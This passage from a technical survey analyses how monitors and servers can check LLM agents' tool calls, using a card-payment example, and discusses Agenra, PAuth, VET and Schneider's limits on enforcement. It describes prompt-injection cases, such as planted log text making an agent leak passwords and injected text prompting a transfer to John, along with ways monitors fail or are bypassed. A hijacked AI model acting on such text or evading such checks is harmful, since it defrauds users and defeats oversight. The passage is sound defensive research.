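3. the recipient is the address stored as `target`, and
4. the user's permissions and the application's own limits each have a send left.

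If all four hold, the monitor deducts one send from both quotas and then runs the mail tool.

The order of those last two steps guards against repeated calls. The monitor deducts the send first and never refunds it, so an agent that loses the confirmation can't send the email again. But if the mail server was down, the agent has used its only attempt and Alice has received nothing. CapLease handles this case better when the service supports it, because a retry returns the earlier result. In Agenra, a developer can at least allow extra attempts for harmless calls, for example by permitting two directory lookups but only one email.

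When rules have quotas, widening one can also block a legitimate task. Suppose a policy permits one deletion of file B and, in a separate rule, one deletion of file A. A developer then widens the first rule to cover either file. Agenra uses the first rule that fits, so deleting A now uses up the only rule that permits deleting B. The agent can no longer complete a legitimate task that deletes A and then B, but it can delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

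Agenra can check whether a policy change would break an existing sequence of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this check on 51 policy changes they wrote. It approved all 21 that preserved the existing sequences and none of the 30 that broke one.

### What Agenra's theorems prove

The part of Agenra that decides on calls is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. The main theorems are:

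| Theorem | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Preservation | After an approved policy change, every sequence of calls that was possible before is still possible | Whether the new policy is safe |
| 7.2 Origin | An operand with an origin rule came from the required tool | Whether that tool worked properly |
| 7.3 Confidentiality | No outgoing message depends on confidential data unless a trusted tool released it | Wrong labels, hidden reads and leaks through timing |
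| 7.4 Authority | Both permission lists cover every call, no count exceeds its quota, and each stored address came from the designated lookup | Whether the address is right |
| 8.1 and 8.3 Bounded analysis | If the analysis finds no forbidden sequence up to a chosen length, the agent can't carry one out | Longer sequences, tool results missing from the model, and policies with origin rules |
| 9.1 Approval | Each protected call uses up an approval issued for exactly that call | Whether the person who approved it judged well |

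Lean checks the proofs of 7.1 and 7.2 for the deployed code. It also checks a restricted form of 7.3 and parts of 7.4 and 9.1. The argument for 8.1 and 8.3 is mostly on paper, though Lean checks a separate search method that runs the deployed code. The theorems assume that calls come one at a time. They also rely on unverified Python code to translate the policy and run exactly the call that Lean approved.

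Theorem 7.1 does not guarantee safety. The check approves raising the email quota from one to two because this preserves everything the agent could do before, but the agent can then email Alice twice.

No theorem can supply a rule that the developer forgot. The first version of the report policy had no `origin` rule, so the agent could send Alice any public text. In trials, attacked agents proposed five emails that that version would have allowed and the new `origin` rule refuses. The new rule still doesn't restrict what goes into `Sanitize`, so an agent could run an attacker's text through that tool and send the result. Shivakumar and colleagues give a further rule that prevents this.

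The monitor also depends on its trusted sources being correct. If an attacker changed Alice's entry in the directory, the monitor would store the false address and allow the email. Theorem 7.4 would still hold, because the address did come from the designated lookup.

The trials show that Agenra can stop attacks, but not that it does so better than simpler code. Without a guard, attacks made the Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and the Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra and a short hand-written guard each reduced both figures to zero. Under attack, Qwen finished the task in 5 of 20 runs, with or without a guard. In later trials with newer Claude models, none of the measured attacks succeeded, even without a guard.

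### The four test calls in Agenra

For the running task, a developer could permit one transfer of up to 500 dollars to Citi. Agenra can limit an operand to a list of values or a range, but not to a formula, so this policy would allow a transfer of 301 dollars.

The developer could close this gap with a small trusted tool that takes a balance, reports an error if the balance is 1000 dollars or less, and otherwise returns a quarter of it. One origin rule would require the transfer's amount to come from this tool, and another would require the tool's input to come from Citi's balance lookup. The 1000-dollar condition would also hold, because a failed call gives the agent no result to use.

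| Call to Chase | One transfer to Citi, at most 500 dollars | The same, with the trusted tool and origin rules |
|---|---|---|
| The right call | Accepted | Accepted |
| The wrong amount | Accepted | Refused |
| The wrong payee | Refused | Refused |
| The repetition | Refused | Refused |

With the stricter policy, the monitor refuses even 300 dollars if the agent did the division itself, because the policy requires the number to come from the tool, even when the agent gets the same result. An honest agent therefore has to know to use the tool.

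Agenra can therefore handle all four calls, including the repetition that PAuth's rules allow. But somebody has to write this policy for a task the user has just typed. Shivakumar and colleagues leave the application to interpret the user's request. That is reasonable for a company whose agent sends the same kind of report every day. A general assistant would need a model to write the policies, and its guarantee would then depend on that model, as PAuth's does.

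### What Chase gains from a monitor

A monitor has some information that Chase lacks. It sees the agent's calls to every server, so it can detect whether the agent has already paid the bill from another bank. It can also see which web pages the agent read before requesting a payment.

Chase can't see the monitor's checks, so a transfer that a monitor has approved looks the same as one from an agent without a monitor. To rely on the monitor, Chase would need to know who operates it, that its policy fits the task, and that the agent has no other route to the account. A company could partly assure Chase of this by running the monitor on its own server, as with PAuth's proxy, and signing each approved call, but Chase would then have to trust the company.

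A monitor on the same machine as the agent still helps against prompt injection, but malware that controls the machine can change the monitor's rules, or take the token and call Chase directly. The monitor then gives Chase no protection, even if it signs its approvals, because the malware could use the signing key too.

The designs exclude this case. Shivakumar and colleagues require the application to protect the monitor from modification and note that their Python interface doesn't isolate it from arbitrary code. Fan and colleagues include the agent's framework in PACT's trusted computing base. Sequeira and colleagues assume the software around the model is trustworthy. PAuth doesn't assume this, so it needs the servers to do the checking.

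The monitor in *PACE* (2026) keeps a record that it can add to but not rewrite, so that someone else can recheck a decision without rerunning the agent. If Chase received this record with each payment, it could check whether the monitor had applied its rules correctly. But Chase would learn much of what the monitor had kept private. Malware on the machine could also have invented the $1,200 balance in the record. To rule out an invented balance, Chase would need Citi to sign it, as in a PAuth envelope.

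## Limits that apply to every such check

A bank running PAuth, a wallet checking a mandate and a monitor beside the agent all compare a call with a rule and accept or refuse it. Better engineering can close many of their gaps, such as PAuth's failure to count payments. Even a flawless implementation would have other limits, because they come from the user's words or from how little a server can observe and do.

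### Ambiguous tasks

Sharma and colleagues assume that each task has one meaning and treat ambiguity as a separate problem that needs its own solution. They argue that OAuth scopes are too broad even for a perfectly clear task, and that clarifying a vague task doesn't narrow the scopes. To resolve ambiguity, they suggest that the agent restate the task and ask the user to confirm it.

This argument shows that ambiguity isn't what makes OAuth scopes too broad. But PAuth depends on the meaning of the user's sentence in a way that OAuth does not. A credit card can have both a current balance and a statement balance. If the current balance is 1200 dollars and the statement balance is 900, the running task requires a 300 dollar payment on one reading and no payment on the other. Chase's model has to choose between them, although the sentence doesn't specify which balance the user meant.

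Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot settle all such questions in advance. New sub-goals come up while an agent works, and some ambiguities depend on facts missing from the prompt, such as what the user considers off limits. A better model can't supply those facts. They cite a study in which agents that could ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74 percent.

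Wang and colleagues also reviewed 21 agent products. Fifteen ask users to approve individual actions, 16 let users set boundaries and 14 accept written policies. None automatically checks each action against the user's prompt, which they take as evidence that human participation is more reliable. The review is weak evidence about checks on servers, because the products are agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and it would not have found a check that runs at a bank. It also covers products only up to April 2026, a month after PAuth was published. The popularity of approval prompts doesn't show that they work either, since Wang and colleagues describe users as "OK-button machines".

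When Sharma and colleagues reworded the AuthBench tasks, they added details that a server could enforce exactly. One original task asked for a calendar reminder to book a table but gave no time, and they added "from 18:00 to 19:00". Another asked how much time the user had to get to a lunch, and the new version specified the time between the end of an earlier meeting and the lunch. But no translator could have worked out 18:00 from the original words.

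A server can therefore give an exact guarantee about a reading of the task, but only the user can say whether that reading is right. Chase can ask the user what "balance" means if its model detects that the word has two meanings, but if the model picks one without flagging the ambiguity, neither Chase nor the user will know that there was a choice to make.

### Tasks that leave the choice to the agent

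Someone who asks an agent to "book the best hotel in Lisbon for Friday" wants it to use its judgment. A server can repeat the calculation that finds the cheapest hotel, but choosing the best one requires weighing reviews, location and comfort, so no single booking follows from the task. A PAuth rule for this request would contain a placeholder for the hotel, so the server would ask the user about any hotel the agent chose.

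Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out what it would mean for an agent to carry out such a task correctly. They compare the agent to a compiler, which must preserve the meaning of the program it translates. Their definition has four conditions. Three concern untrusted data that the agent reads, and tool integrity concerns the software it runs. The last column applies them to a server that has the signed task:

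| Condition | What it requires | What the server can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action results from the user's instructions, not from planted text | Whether the call matches a rule derived from the task |
| Data flow integrity | Data reach only permitted destinations | The source of values that other servers signed, but not of text the agent wrote |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text does not change the agent's decisions | Only whether the choice is within limits the user stated |
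| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it advertises | Nothing that a tool does on the user's own machine |

Data flow is partly checkable. Suppose a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and text planted in a log file makes the agent include passwords in the report. The mail server receives a permitted recipient and some text, but no record of where each line came from. A monitor that tracks sources, such as PACT, is better able to stop this.

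Judgment is harder. Qu and colleagues express the condition as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d is the data the agent has to read, δ is added text that doesn't affect the right answer, and J is the agent's decision. For example, a hotel might add to its listing that "leading travel experts consider this the finest hotel in the city". The agent should make the same choice with or without that sentence.

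The booking server sees only the choice the agent made after reading the sentence. To test the equation, it would also need to know what the agent would have chosen without reading it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that a mechanism that only watches a program run cannot enforce this kind of requirement, because checking it means comparing several executions and the mechanism observes only one. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and concludes that their guardrails cannot enforce such requirements on an action's purpose.

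The agent's supplier could run the agent twice, with and without the suspect text. But the supplier would have to know which text was irrelevant, and a language model may make different calls on two runs even with the same input.

An agent can also satisfy the equation and still choose badly. If it always divides 1200 by four and gets 301, it gives the same wrong answer with or without the planted text. The condition also doesn't clearly cover false statements of fact. A false claim in a listing that a rival hotel is full isn't irrelevant text, because it would affect the right answer if it were true. The condition handles flattery better than lies of this kind, and false claims about stock were the hardest merchant attack to block in the AP2 tests.

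Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully enforces instruction and data flow integrity, but not judgment integrity, because its rules govern calls rather than the reasoning behind them. They found no existing defence that covered all four conditions.

A server can check some choices if the user replaces "best" with a formula. The language in the revised PAuth paper can filter a list and find its maximum, so it could express "the highest-rated hotel under 200 dollars". With a signed list of hotels, the server could confirm that the agent had booked that hotel. However, the agent would no longer use its judgment about the reviews, which may be why the user asked it. Alternatively, the agent can recommend a hotel and the user can sign a task that names it.

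### Why undecidability does not rule out a check

*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), likens predicting an agent's behaviour to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. No method can do this for every program.

The proof supposes that a checker can always tell whether an agent will ever break a given set of permissions. For any program M and input w, we can build an agent whose only instructions are to simulate M on w and to delete the system's files if and only if M finishes. The checker would classify this agent as unsafe exactly when M finishes on w. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

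The survey similarly argues against checks that judge only the next action in its context. An agent that lists the files in a folder may be preparing to delete them, and the checker would have to predict the rest of the run to find out.

The proof is sound, but Chase can compare each transfer request with a rule when it arrives, without knowing whether the agent will ever send a wrong one. If the agent in the proof eventually requests the deletion, a server that accepts only steps of the user's task will refuse it. The argument about preparation is weaker for the same reason, since a harmful call must match a rule of its own to be accepted, whatever came before it.

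The comparison always finishes because a PAuth rule has no loops. Checking the card payment takes five short steps, and a search for the cheapest item goes through a finite list. The work can still grow quickly, because a rule needs a variant for each combination of conditional values. Ten independent two-way choices could produce 1,024 variants, though everyday requests rarely have that many choices.

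In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a more general result for gates that decide before an irreversible call. If the gate has enough memory to detect when a sequence of calls becomes forbidden, it can enforce the policy by evaluating one step of the rule for each call. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each payee by keeping a daily running total for each one.

Analysing a policy in advance can be harder than enforcing it. If a policy uses two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always determine whether the policy is trivial. An algorithm can always determine this for a class of policies whose counters only go up, which includes spending caps. A bank may therefore be able to apply a rule to every call but not to answer every question about what the rule allows.

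The harder problem is translating the user's sentence into the rule. Ordinary language has no formal definition, so a computer can't prove that the translation is correct. Schneider noted that software engineers have long faced this problem with informal requirements. They usually work out what the formal version implies and test it on examples. Chase could do this for the user. For the running task, it could show that it would pay nothing at a balance of 900 dollars, nothing at exactly 1000, and 300 at 1200. If the model had mistranslated "over 1000" as "at least 1000", the second example would show a payment.

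### Refusing calls cannot complete a task

Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it before it takes a forbidden one. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run violates a safety property at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. For example, a forbidden transfer to John is a violation as soon as it happens. The requirement that the agent pay the card isn't a safety property, because an agent that hasn't paid yet might still do so.

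In Schneider's example, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller act, so it can't guarantee that the customer gets what they paid for.

An agent may read the balance from Citi and then stop, either because of instructions on a web page or because it lost track of the task. In both cases, execution still counts as faithful, but the card remains unpaid and the user may owe a late fee.

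Leaving out a step can also make another step harmful. If a user writes, "Start my new car insurance and cancel the old policy," an agent that only cancels leaves the user uninsured, even though the cancellation is part of the task. If the user instead writes, "Once the new policy has started, cancel the old one," the old insurer could refuse to cancel until it saw signed proof of the new policy. The agent might still do nothing, but the user would stay insured.

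Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Pay by Friday" is a safety property, since an agent that violates it does so at a definite moment. But Chase can't enforce it by refusing calls, because refusing calls can't stop Friday from passing. Schneider made the same point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

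Some systems can delay an action as well as refuse it. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A system can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that has to decide at once can't enforce it, because it can't retract a completed payment, and refusing the payment would block agents that were going to confirm it. An escrow company holds money for this purpose, and a bank that offers holds could do the same. The agent still has to start the payment.

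Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much a gate can help. Their agents carried out procurement projects for a simulated user, who asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, not using step-by-step reasoning, the share of projects without a single error depended on how the agent received the record of the task:

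| Arrangement | Projects without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist, shown every turn | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instructions, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% |

In one project, the agent repeated a step that the checklist had marked as done, which is the kind of mistake that leads to a repeated payment. A gate prevents this well, but it cannot prevent some other errors, including omission. A simple program that attempted every step the user mentioned, with no memory of earlier ones, got every project right behind a gate that kept a perfect record. A program that attempted nothing would never trigger the gate or finish a project.

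Zhang and colleagues also tested tasks in which the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when to act. On these tasks, enforcing the gate's decisions made a smaller model perform worse than it did with the conversation alone. The benefit of enforcement depends on how reliably the system identifies which step is due.

A server cannot force the agent to act, but it may be able to detect a missing step. In the running task, Chase learns the balance only when the agent sends Citi's envelope, so if the agent never calls, Chase can't tell whether a payment was due. Citi has the signed task and the balance, and can see that no payment has arrived, so it could send the user a reminder.

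### Facts that only the agent reports

A check is worth no more than the information it uses. Schneider required a monitor's input to match what the program really does and the program to have no way of changing the monitor's memory. The same applies to the facts in a call. Suppose the user adds "after I confirm the amount" to the card task, or asks the agent to pay a gardener "once he has finished". Chase could write rules for these conditions, but their value would depend on who reported that they held:

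| What Chase checks | Who supplies it | Can a hijacked agent falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The card balance | Citi, with a signature | No |
| The date | Chase's own clock | No |
| Earlier payments for this task | Chase's own records | No |
| "The user confirmed the amount" | The agent | Yes |
| "The gardener has finished" | The agent | Yes |

The user could confirm the amount directly with Chase, which would make that condition checkable. Checking whether the gardener did the work is harder, because the only other obvious witness is the gardener, who wants to be paid. Even when the agent cannot falsify a fact, other people may still be able to manipulate it. For example, a stranger's payment of 10.00 could match the rule for a refund.

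In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can tell which requirements a fixed check can settle. For example, code can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires judgment. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) classified 832 individual conditions from six collections of text. With variations in the instructions and wording, they produced about 22,000 labels.

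The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappa scores of 0.92 to 0.99. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. No model was consistently cautious. Among conditions that require judgment, GPT-4o wrongly labeled 1 percent as checkable in the regulatory texts, but 71 percent in the rules for a credit agent.

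The credit agent's rules led all four models to err in the same direction. One rule forbids the agent to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a program that reads it can confirm only that the agent claimed to have consent. The rule looks easy to check because the field has a yes-or-no value.

Rhodes proposes a method, COVER, that has a model write the check and accepts it only if it uses fields the agent cannot write, its result changes when those fields change, and its result stays the same when the record is reworded. If a check fails any of these tests, a judge has to assess the condition instead.

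All four models classified 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions as checkable, and automating all 41 would have been wrong for seven. COVER automated 20, three of them wrongly. It made fewer errors in total, but its error rate was similar, 15 percent compared with 17, and the numbers are too small to show a difference. The records were synthetic, the rules came from a single agent, and Rhodes assumed that the agent wasn't trying to attack the check. The study therefore gives better evidence of the problem than of the solution. Most of the models are old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added wrongly classified as checkable 92 percent of the judgment conditions in the agent rules.

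Asking a model again did not reveal its mistakes. Rhodes had a model extract the facts for each check five times, and the consistency of its answers was no better than chance at separating checkable conditions from judgment calls. For PAuth, this suggests that translating a task several times and comparing the programs would miss an error the model makes every time. COVER's tests also cannot show that a check covers the whole requirement. In one case, the check tested only one of a rule's three parts. A translation of the card task might leave out the 1000-dollar condition in the same way.

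### Proof that the declared agent ran

Chase could also ask for proof that the agent ran as its supplier describes. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called VET (Verifiable Execution Traces). It guards against a hosting company that switches the agent's model, alters its input or invents its output.

Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and specifies how to verify the output of each. One method is a Web Proof, in which an independent notary takes part in the agent's encrypted connection to a service. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a commitment to them. The agent's host can later reveal selected parts and prove that they are genuine. The service doesn't need new software.

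Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that attaches proofs to its decisions. With Web Proofs for the model, an authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average. In separate tests, the first message of a session took 15 to 80 percent longer than an ordinary call. By the 32nd, messages took about two to eight times as long as an ordinary call. These delays would be acceptable for an occasional card payment.

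In VET, an output is authentic if it appears in a valid run of the declared agent. This definition doesn't include the user's task. Suppose the declared model follows an instruction planted in a web page and requests a transfer to John. Every proof is valid because the right model ran, the website really sent that page, and nobody altered the request. Chase has strong evidence that the declared agent requested the payment, even though the user never wanted it.

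VET does address some of the dangers described at the start, such as a dishonest application that changes a transfer after the model has requested it. Its proofs could also help PAuth when Citi offers only OAuth and doesn't sign the balance. A Web Proof could show that Citi's website reported 1200 dollars, if Chase trusted the notary. VET doesn't yet prevent someone from reusing an old proof, so Chase would also need to see the date in Citi's reply to know that the balance was current.
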